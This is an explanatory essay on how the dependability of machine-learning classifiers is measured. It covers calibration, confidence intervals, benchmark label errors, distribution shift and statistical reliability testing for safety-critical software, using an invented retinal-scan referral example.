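# How dependable a machine-learning classifier is, and how that is measured

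## What it means to depend on a classifier

A classifier is a learned program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, factories use them to spot defective parts, and hospitals use them to sort medical images by urgency. A training procedure derives the sorting rules from examples that people have already labelled, and the developer then checks the trained program on other labelled examples. The share of these that it classifies correctly is its accuracy.

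A hospital that relies on a classifier needs to know how often it will be wrong on the hospital's own patients, whether next year's version will classify the same patient the same way, and whether a high confidence score means the answer is likely to be right. Engineers group such concerns under the term dependability.

### From a scan to a label

Take an invented example, which runs through everything that follows. A classifier receives a photograph of a patient's retina and outputs one of two labels: "referral", meaning that an eye specialist should see the patient, or "no referral". The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. From the pixel values the network computes one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns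 them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses the usual definitions for the other quantities: the predicted label is the class with the highest logit, the softmax confidence is the largest $p_j$, and the margin is the difference between the two highest logits.

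Suppose that for one scan the logits are 3.1 for "referral" and 0.9 for "no referral". Their exponentials are about 22.2 and 2.5, so softmax gives 0.90 and 0.10. The label is "referral", the confidence is 0.90 and the margin is 2.2. Adding the same amount to both logits would not change the label, confidence or margin, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. With two classes, the margin therefore determines the confidence, and vice versa. With three or more, scans with the same margin can have different confidences, because the confidence also depends on the logits of the classes below the runner-up.

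The softmax formula does not guarantee that a label with a score of 0.90 has a 90% chance of being right. It would also turn the logits of an untrained network into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right, and it has to be measured.

### Training, testing and accuracy

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, write down the standard training setup. There are $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$, and all of them come independently from one unknown distribution. The learning algorithm looks for weights $\theta$ that make this sum small:

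$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i,\theta)\big) + R(\theta)$$

The loss $\ell$ penalizes a poor output on one example, and $R$ penalizes extreme solutions. For classifiers the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. On the scan above it would be 0.11 if the patient does need a referral and 2.3 if not, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Training typically starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which tends to lower the sum. A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

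A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep back a test set that they don't use in training. Accuracy is the fraction of the test set that the network labels correctly. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that the error rate on the test set is used to predict the error rate on data that nobody has seen yet.

The invented classifier makes 100 mistakes on a test set of 1,000 scans, 200 of which need referral. Of those mistakes, 40 are missed referrals and 60 are false alarms.

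| | Needs referral | Needs no referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "referral" | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Label "no referral" | 40 | 740 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The classifier's 90% accuracy is an average over groups with quite different error rates. It is wrong on about 5% of the 780 scans it labels "no referral" and 27% of the 220 it labels "referral". It misses one in five of the patients who need a specialist.

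Now the developer trains the network again, changing only the random seed. The new copy also makes 100 mistakes on the same test set, so its accuracy is identical, but it mislabels 50 scans that the old one got right and correctly labels 50 that the old one got wrong. Researchers use the term churn for the share of inputs that two trained versions label differently, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

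### Failure and dependability

Computer engineers settled much of the vocabulary of dependability before neural networks came into wide use. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines its terms broadly enough to cover a single logic gate or a computer network together with its operators. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the service deviates from correct service. A failure results from an error, which is a wrong part of the system's internal state, and the cause of an error is called a fault.

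Machine learning uses the word "error" differently. An "error rate" counts wrong outputs, which are failures in the engineers' scheme. For a classifier, a failure is a wrong decision on one input in use, judged against the correct label. The 100 mistakes on the test scans are not strictly failures, because no patient's care depended on them, but they are evidence about future failures.

The correct label can be debatable. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service may fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification described the system's function badly. A classifier often has little specification beyond the labels people gave to the examples, so when specialists disagree about a scan, an apparent mistake may only be a difference of opinion. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends that researchers compare any score with the disagreement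 among human raters.

The 2004 taxonomy defines dependability in two ways. The original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", which requires grounds for the trust and not just good luck. The alternative definition gives a test, which is whether the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This allows for some failures, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Severity counts as well as frequency because forty missed referrals, which may mean that some people lose their sight, can be worse than sixty false alarms, which lead to sixty unnecessary appointments.

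Dependability is an umbrella term, and Avižienis and colleagues place five attributes under it:

- availability, or readiness to give correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, the capacity to undergo repairs and modifications

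They mean all of these attributes as matters of degree and probability, since no real system is free of faults. A system can also have one attribute without another. For example, a classifier that rarely fails is still unsafe if its few failures affect the patients who most urgently need treatment.

The British Standards Institution defines reliability as the probability that an item will perform a required function under stated conditions for a stated time, as quoted in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2020). Because a classifier answers one input at a time, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) replaces the stated time with a single input and uses the probability that the classifier will mislabel the next one. The stated conditions become the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the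 inputs the classifier will meet in use. Reliability in this sense therefore depends on both the classifier and where it is used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same point from software engineering, where the same program can be far more reliable for some users than for others.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

The engineering meaning, rarely failing in use, is only one of three that appear in papers on machine learning.

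In measurement theory, an instrument is reliable if it gives the same result when a measurement is repeated. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is perfectly reliable in this sense, though its readings are always wrong. For a classifier, reliability depends on what is repeated. Running the same finished network twice on the same photograph of an eye will normally produce the same label, so this tests little. Retraining the network is a harder test, as is photographing the same eye again in slightly different light, and a classifier may pass either of these and fail the other.

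Other writers apply the term "reliability" to single predictions. *Trust me if you can* (2024), a survey of programs that predict how cancers respond to drugs, defines it as the degree of trust in a prediction for one new case. Schulam and Saria call this "pointwise reliability", and they want it because a model with a low average error can still be badly wrong on particular kinds of input. A doctor treating one patient needs to know whether the prediction for that patient can be trusted. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* observes that accuracy is measured across a whole range of patients, and that it is hard to tell from that figure which particular people the model is likely to be wrong about.

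Doubt about a single scan can come from an ambiguous image, whose correct label would stay uncertain however much training data there was. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt can also come from too little training data, in which case more examples would remove it. Simeone (2026) calls this kind epistemic in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*.

Papers often use "reliability" in all three senses. In *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) take their principles from reliability engineering (prevent failures, identify them, repair them). They then use "point-wise reliability" for the checking of individual outputs, and end by calling for a system that "behaves consistently as intended and is not error prone", which combines repeatability with rarity of failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor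 and colleagues (2026) use the word even more broadly, as a heading for the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. "Dependability" already covers that broad meaning, so "reliability" is more useful if it keeps its engineering meaning, with "repeatability" and "trust in a single prediction" for the other two.

### A program that always answers "no referral"

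Imagine a rival to the scan classifier. It ignores the photograph and always outputs "no referral" with confidence 0.8.

Since 800 of the 1,000 test scans need no referral, the program is 80% accurate. It is perfectly stable, because neither a new seed nor a change to the image can alter its answer. Its confidence is always 0.8 and it is right 80% of the time, so it is also perfectly calibrated. But it is useless, because it misses all 200 patients who need a specialist.

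Accuracy does rank it below the real classifier, by ten percentage points, but only because referrals are fairly common in this example. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) considers data where the rare class makes up about one case in a hundred. Always naming the common class is then 99% accurate, which is better than a published classifier's respectable-looking 97%.

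The calibration result also holds in general. Simeone shows that a predictor that ignores its input and always states the overall class frequencies is calibrated. Such a predictor can even score better than one that reports the true probability of each case. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), it scores at least as well on the calibration measures known until then.

Real networks can also be stable without being correct. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes, including slight rotation, blur and added noise, to the inputs of models trained on a retinal imaging task, and found that many of the wrong predictions were stable.

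Another single measure, the share of needed referrals that a program catches, can also mislead. The scan classifier catches 80% and its rival catches none, so the measure seems to rank them correctly. But a program that always answers "referral" would score 100% while sending 800 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

Ferrer and Ramos make a more serious proposal, which is to score a classifier's probabilities by the expected loss from the decisions based on them. They object to reporting calibration next to accuracy because, when one system is better calibrated and another is more accurate, the two figures don't determine which to use. Their idea works well on the example. Even a crude version that uses only the labels correctly ranks the useless program, which always answers "no referral", last. If one missed referral counts as much as ten false alarms, the scan classifier's mistakes total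 460 units, compared with 800 for referring everybody and 2,000 for the useless program.

If a missed referral is more than 18.5 times as bad as a false alarm, however, referring everybody has a lower expected cost than following the classifier's labels. Expected cost also doesn't cover everything a clinic might care about. The retrained copy could have the same expected cost as the original and still give different answers to many patients. Ferrer and Ramos are probably right about how to compare two sets of probabilities, but repeatability and the classifier's behaviour on patients unlike those in the test set are separate matters. Rabanser and colleagues meet a similar difficulty with their agents. They average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but deliberately leave safety out, because they think an average would hide rare catastrophes.

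### The questions to ask

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) handles the problem by giving each property its own question, such as whether the same task yields the same outcome twice, or whether the system is correct when it is confident. For a clinic that is thinking of using the scan classifier, the list looks like this:

- How much do 100 mistakes on 1,000 scans establish about the true error rate?
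- How often will the classifier fail on the patients who actually come to the clinic?
- Which decisions would change if the developer retrained it with another random seed?
- Would different training data, or another model of equal accuracy, decide a given patient's case differently?
- Can a small change to the photograph flip the label?
- When the stated confidence is 0.9, is the label right nine times in ten?
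- Do the mistakes have lower confidence than the correct answers, so that a doctor could catch them?
- Does testing the stability of a prediction add anything to what its confidence already gives?
- Do the same measurements work when the classifier is a language model?
- If the clinic had all these answers, what would they entitle it to claim?

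## What a test score can and cannot support

The scan classifier in the invented example got 900 of its 1,000 test scans right. Anyone who concludes that it will be right for 90% of a clinic's patients assumes that the test set is large enough for luck to matter little, that its labels are correct, and that the clinic's patients resemble the people in the test set. More test scans from the same source would reduce the effect of luck, but they would not correct wrong labels or make the test set more like the clinic's patients.

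### The size of the sample

Let $\theta$ be the classifier's true accuracy on the population that the test scans come from. If the scans are independent of one another, the number of correct answers among $n$ scans follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is $n\theta$ and its variance is $n\theta(1-\theta)$. The observed accuracy $\hat\theta$ is that number divided by $n$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. Nobody knows $\theta$, so the usual recipe puts the observed accuracy in its place. For large $n$ the binomial distribution is close to a normal one, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. This gives the 95% confidence interval:

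$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}$$

With $\hat\theta = 0.9$ and $n = 1000$, the standard deviation is 0.0095 and the 95% interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. The "95%" means that if many people each drew their own test set and applied the formula, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many scans.

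The figures a doctor cares about are often less certain than the accuracy. Only 200 of the test scans need referral, so the same formula gives a range of 74.5% to 85.5% for the share of these that the classifier catches.

The normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), is poor for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked it by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper on testing language models. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets an interval of zero width, which implies that its true accuracy is certainly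 100%, and for 17 out of 20 the interval extends above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. The Wilson interval contains every value of $\theta$ for which the observed accuracy is within 1.96 standard deviations of $\theta$, where the standard deviation is calculated from that $\theta$ rather than estimated from the data. For the scan classifier it runs from 88.0% to 91.7%, so the choice of interval hardly matters for a test set of this size. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no sample size above which the simple formula becomes safe. There is little reason to look for one, since the better intervals are just as easy to compute, though very rare failures need a separate bound.

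All of this assumes that the test cases are independent. If the test set contains both eyes of each patient, the classifier will tend to get both right or both wrong, so 1,000 such scans carry less information than scans of 1,000 different people. Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. When the simulations included such groups, even a standard correction for grouped questions gave intervals that missed the true value too often on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping did well at every test size.

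### The correctness of the labels

In 2021 many researchers still treated the labels of standard test sets as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten of the most widely used test sets. They used a trained network to estimate class probabilities for examples whose labels it had not trained on. From these probabilities they estimated how many labels were wrong, and they flagged that many examples, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeded that of the given label. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest data sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five confirmed it.

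About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets, with individual rates from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick sketches. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was for years the main test of image classifiers. The researchers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 of its labels, or about 6%.

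Nobody had yet checked the labels that the network had not flagged. When experts reviewed a random sample of these in ImageNet, they rejected 16% of them too, which raised the estimate of label errors in the whole set to nearly 20%. In more than half of the additional cases, however, the experts thought that both the given label and the alternative fitted the picture. The higher estimate therefore includes many photographs that need more than one label, as well as those that were given the wrong one.

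With two classes, a wrong label makes a correct answer count as a mistake and a mistake count as correct. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, a classifier's true accuracy could therefore be up to 3.3 percentage points above or below its measured accuracy. For the scan classifier, that would be more than the 1.9 points of sampling error, and the confidence interval does not account for it.

Label errors matter less for comparing models, at least while they are rare. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models before and after removing the errors and found almost the same order. On the mislabelled photographs alone, the ranking reversed. The model that agreed best with the original wrong labels fell from first to 29th when scored against the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models learn the labellers' systematic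 mistakes. But part of the reversal may come from how they chose the photographs. They flagged the ImageNet errors using the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18. This gave both networks an advantage, because the photographs were ones where ResNet-50 had disagreed with the original label and the label had proved wrong.

Four years later, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen tests on which language models already had near-perfect scores. They gave every question to several models, checked by hand those that at least one model got wrong, and corrected wrong answers or removed badly written questions. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, they found 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer. For example, one question described cows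 in ten stalls but then asked about twenty stalls.

Cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2 on the GSM8K sample, and from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another arithmetic test. So people who had blamed the last few per cent of errors on bad questions were largely right about SVAMP and half right about GSM8K. But the bad questions had also obscured some real failures. One model correctly worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. The models in this experiment date from January 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, but it is still difficult to tell a model's last few mistakes from errors in the test.

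Both projects used models to find suspicious labels, so their searches would miss a wrong label that every model reproduced. The models' predictions for that example would still be counted as correct. A hospital checking its test set should therefore ask specialists to re-read the scans on which the classifier and the label differ, along with a random sample of those on which they agree.

### A clinic with fewer sick patients

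In the test set, 20% of the scans need referral. Suppose that only 5% of the patients at a screening clinic do. Suppose also that the classifier still catches 80% of those who need a specialist and still raises a false alarm for 7.5% of the others (60 out of 800 in the test). If $\pi$ is the share of patients who need referral, then

$$\text{error rate} = 0.20\,\pi + 0.075\,(1-\pi)$$

$$\text{share of referrals that are justified} = \frac{0.80\,\pi}{0.80\,\pi + 0.075\,(1-\pi)}$$

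Out of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 50 need referral. The classifier catches 40 of them and misses 10, and it also refers about 71 patients who don't need referral.

| | Test set (20% need referral) | Clinic (5% need referral) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 10% | 8.1% |
| Share of referrals that are justified | 73% | 36% |
| Error rate of always answering "no referral" | 20% | 5% |

The classifier's accuracy has gone up, although nearly two in three of its referrals are now unnecessary. The useless program that always answers "no referral" now has a higher accuracy, 95%.

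This calculation is valid only if patients who need referral look the same at the clinic as in the test set, and so do patients who don't. Researchers use the term label shift for a change in class proportions alone. The term would not apply if, say, the clinic's patients had milder disease that is harder to see. Label shift can occur even within a published data set. Kalita and Singh point out that the official training and test parts of OCTMNIST, a set of retinal images, have different class proportions. This partly explains the stable mistakes they found there, because adjusting the models for the new proportions closed about 40% of the gap between the models' stability and accuracy. Statisticians can estimate the new proportions from unlabelled images if nothing else has changed.

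Since accuracy can improve while referrals get worse, somebody has to decide which figures a test should report. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include certain medical devices, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) write in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the Act doesn't define accuracy and ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose. An international standard for assessing classification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, has existed since 2022. In mid-2026, Frohnapfel and colleagues still expected a newer version to replace it as part of the standards that will support the Act.

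### New test sets for old benchmarks

A population can also change in ways that nobody intended. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build new test sets just like the old ones for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions to produce 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

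Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old ImageNet levels. Luck could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point. The results also counted against a more worrying explanation, that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the particular images in the old test sets. If it had, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy. They tended to lose less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

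In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication used human raters' judgements to match the quality of the new images to that of the old ones. After they measured image quality again and corrected the bias, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, so the models were less fragile than the first result suggested. Still, a flaw in image selection had produced a much lower score even in a careful replication, and an ordinary hospital would select its patients far less carefully.

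In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the orderly ranking held more broadly. They trained thousands of models and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on data from elsewhere. On a suitably stretched scale, the points often fell close to a straight line, even across very different kinds of model, both for the rebuilt test sets and for satellite images from later years. The line usually lay below the diagonal, which means that accuracy was lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

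This pattern is not a general law, so a hospital cannot assume that the model with the best test score will be the best in use. The clearest exception was in medical images. On Camelyon17, a task of finding tumour tissue in slides from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue, which is close to the retinal clinic's situation. Even where the pattern holds, finding where the line runs requires labelled data from the new place.

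### Estimating accuracy without labels

A clinic usually has plenty of its own scans and few specialists with time to label them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled scans alone, using the classifier's confidence. The average confidence by itself is a poor estimate because neural networks are often overconfident. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, propose a simple repair, the difference of confidences. It lowers the test accuracy by as much as the average confidence has fallen:

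$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{test accuracy} - (\bar c_{\text{test}} - \bar c_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average confidence on each set of scans. If the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both sets, the excess cancels out.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's error rate by counting low-confidence predictions. The scan classifier made 100 mistakes on 1,000 test scans, so the developer finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of those scans fall below. The estimated error rate at the clinic is the share of its scans that fall below the same level. The 100 low-confidence scans need not be the 100 mistakes, since only the totals have to match.

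Garg and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the true accuracies on many data sets. On naturally collected variants of ImageNet, the better version of thresholded confidence was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, and the difference of confidences was off by 5.8. The estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained kinds of object that the model had never seen. On one such data set, the average errors were 18 and 29 points, respectively.

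They also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift. Unlabelled scans show which photographs occur at the clinic, but not which patients need referral. In the invented example, the clinic would notice that the share of scans the classifier labelled "referral" had dropped from 22% to about 11%. If the reason is label shift, only 36% of those referrals are justified. But the clinic may instead be seeing fewer suspicious-looking photographs, while each photograph is as likely as before to come from a patient who needs a specialist. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, the share of justified referrals could still be 73%. The clinic cannot tell from the unlabelled scans which shift has occurred, so any estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed.

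Experiments are needed to show how often the usual assumptions hold. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models, measuring how well each method ranked models by their real accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Most methods did well when the shift consisted of artificial blur or noise on CIFAR-10 images, the type of data that earlier papers had used most, but many failed on natural changes. On a set of chest X-rays, thresholded confidence scored 0.05 and the difference of confidences scored −0.75, so models that the latter method ranked higher tended to be less accurate. This was a severe test because the researchers had picked women who were ill, a group on which models were known to do badly and for which a hospital would particularly want a warning. On Camelyon17, a method based on how far models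 agree with one another scored −0.64, which suggests that exceptions to the straight-line pattern affect this method too.

A fall in the classifier's confidence at a new clinic is a good reason to investigate, but steady confidence is only weak evidence that it is still accurate. The dependable way to measure accuracy there is to have specialists label a large random sample of the clinic's own scans. If 5% of patients need referral, 200 labelled scans will include only about ten from such patients, too few for a precise estimate of how many the classifier misses.

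## The probability of failure in use

A clinic that installs the scan classifier wants to know the chance that it will mislabel the next patient's photograph. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call this the probability of failure per classification. It depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the classifier will meet in use. Let $Op(x)$ be the density of input $x$ under the profile, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is then

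$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

An assessor can make the profile very narrow. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the profile of a self-driving car's safety monitor covers only daytime driving on dry city streets, at junctions with traffic lights and within one range of speeds. A failure rate for those conditions does not apply to driving in rain.

A labelled random sample is enough to estimate the probability of failure for the scan classifier, which fails on roughly one scan in ten. Claims about failure rates are much harder to support when failures are so rare that the sample contains none. Software engineers faced this problem with the systems that shut down nuclear reactors and control aircraft, long before neural networks were common.

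### Tests without a failure

Suppose that a classifier labels $n$ inputs correctly in a row, all drawn independently from the profile. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. The failure rate at which this probability drops to 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With any higher failure rate, a run this long would occur less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, this is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how plausible a low rate was before the tests. A claim of one failure in 10,000 needs some 30,000 tests without failure,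 and about 46,000 if the tester wants 99% confidence. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 tests for 95% confidence.

This method is feasible for some real targets. For Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the target was one failure per 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system and one per 10,000 for its hardwired backup. A reactor test has a clear right answer, but a specialist would have to label each of 30,000 retinal scans. The labels would also have to be far more accurate than those in popular test sets. At the 3.3% error rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for those sets, about 1,000 of the 30,000 labels would be wrong, and a perfect classifier would appear to fail about 1,000 times.

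### Where testing runs out

The flight-critical parts of an airliner should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion simulated flights without a failure. One test rig would need 3.4 million years, and a thousand rigs would need 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level.

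Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of faults that programmers have found and repaired, but these also need too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write their own versions of the same program and let the versions check one another. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail together only once in 100 million. But testing the joint failure rate directly, which could justify assuming independence, would take 300 million demands, about as long as the test this approach was meant to replace. In a related paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they add that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Assuming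 independence would be even riskier for two neural networks that learned from the same photographs.

The arithmetic has held up well. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also finds that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for its highest integrity level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

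Most replies therefore change what the tests have to show. One is that few systems need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Sizewell B's targets, for example, were less strict. Another is to release a system in stages. In Salako and Muhammad's confidence bootstrapping, past safe operation supports a claim about a short period ahead, and safe operation in that period then supports a claim about a longer one. This limits the early risk, but it makes the first users part of the test.

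A third reply is to use evidence from outside the tests. A reactor protection program may be simple enough that engineers have good reason to believe it contains no faults. Developers of a neural network that reads photographs cannot make that argument, but they may still have reason to believe that it probably meets some reliability target. The difficulty is to give that belief weight without letting optimism replace testing.

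### The most pessimistic prior

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, which would mean explaining, for example, why the failure rate has a 4% chance and not a 7% chance of falling between two particular values. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only the few beliefs they can defend.

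Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider software that must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The developers aimed for one failure in 100,000, and the assessor is 75% confident that they succeeded. The assessor states no other belief about the failure rate, so infinitely many priors are consistent with the stated belief. Each would give a different confidence that the software meets the requirement after $n$ tests without failure, and the method finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence.

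To see where that prior puts its probability, imagine a hostile critic who must respect the assessor's 75% but may choose everything else:

1. The 75% has to go on failure rates of one in 100,000 or less. The critic puts it all on exactly one in 100,000, because of the permitted rates this one makes a run of successes least likely.
2. The other 25% can go anywhere above that. The critic puts it just above one in 10,000, where the software breaks the requirement but is still as likely as possible to pass the tests.
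3. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the software meets the requirement:

$$\frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

This method reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, compared with 30,000 from testing alone. An assessor who started with 50% confidence instead of 75% would need about 32,700 tests, so a weak prior belief saves no testing. The comparison is loose, because "95%" means different things in the two methods.

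The critic's beliefs matter even if nobody holds them, because the assessor's evidence does not rule them out. The result is pessimistic only for the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior changes with the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. For example, the prior that is worst for "the failure rate is below one in 10,000" is not the worst for "the next 1,000 demands will all succeed".

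The 75% figure is the most obvious target for criticism because it comes from experts' judgment of the development process, earlier tests and comparable systems. Structured interviews can reveal the experts' reasoning, but they don't guarantee that it is correct. Repeating the calculation with lower values is a sensible precaution. If using 60% would change the decision, the decision depends more on the experts' judgment than on the tests.

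### When the tests depend on one another

Both calculations so far treat the tests as independent. In practice, a self-driving car that enters fog may fail several times in succession, and a tester may accidentally draw every case from an easy part of the profile. Salako and Zhao let the assessor quantify doubt about independence. Their model has a second unknown besides the failure rate, the probability that one failure will follow another.

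Suppose that the assessor from the previous example gives a 1% probability to positive dependence, meaning that successes tend to follow successes and failures tend to follow failures. The critic now has a better story. Perhaps the tests are perfectly dependent, so that every result simply repeats the first. Software that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then pass the whole series with a probability of 0.9999, however long the series was. Salako and Zhao's formula gives these levels of confidence:

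| Tests without failure | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20,500 | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

When doubt about the tests' independence is included, confidence peaks and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate. The critic has assumed that good software fails once in 100,000 demands. Such software would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests, so a record that long is better explained by perfectly dependent tests, which make a long run of passes no less likely than a short one. If the assessor's 75% were instead a belief that the software has no faults, confidence would level off at about 98.7%.

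A few failures can eventually increase an assessor's confidence, because a record that contains both successes and failures rules out perfectly dependent tests. After enough further successes, the confidence can approach certainty. Salako and Zhao show this for a fleet of self-driving cars that must have no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the record of American drivers. In a long enough trial, the assessor has less confidence in a fleet with no failures than in one with a few. Each failure still adds greatly to the distance the fleet must then cover, and consecutive failures add more. If the assessor began with strong enough suspicions of dependence, isolated failures can also keep the confidence at zero permanently.

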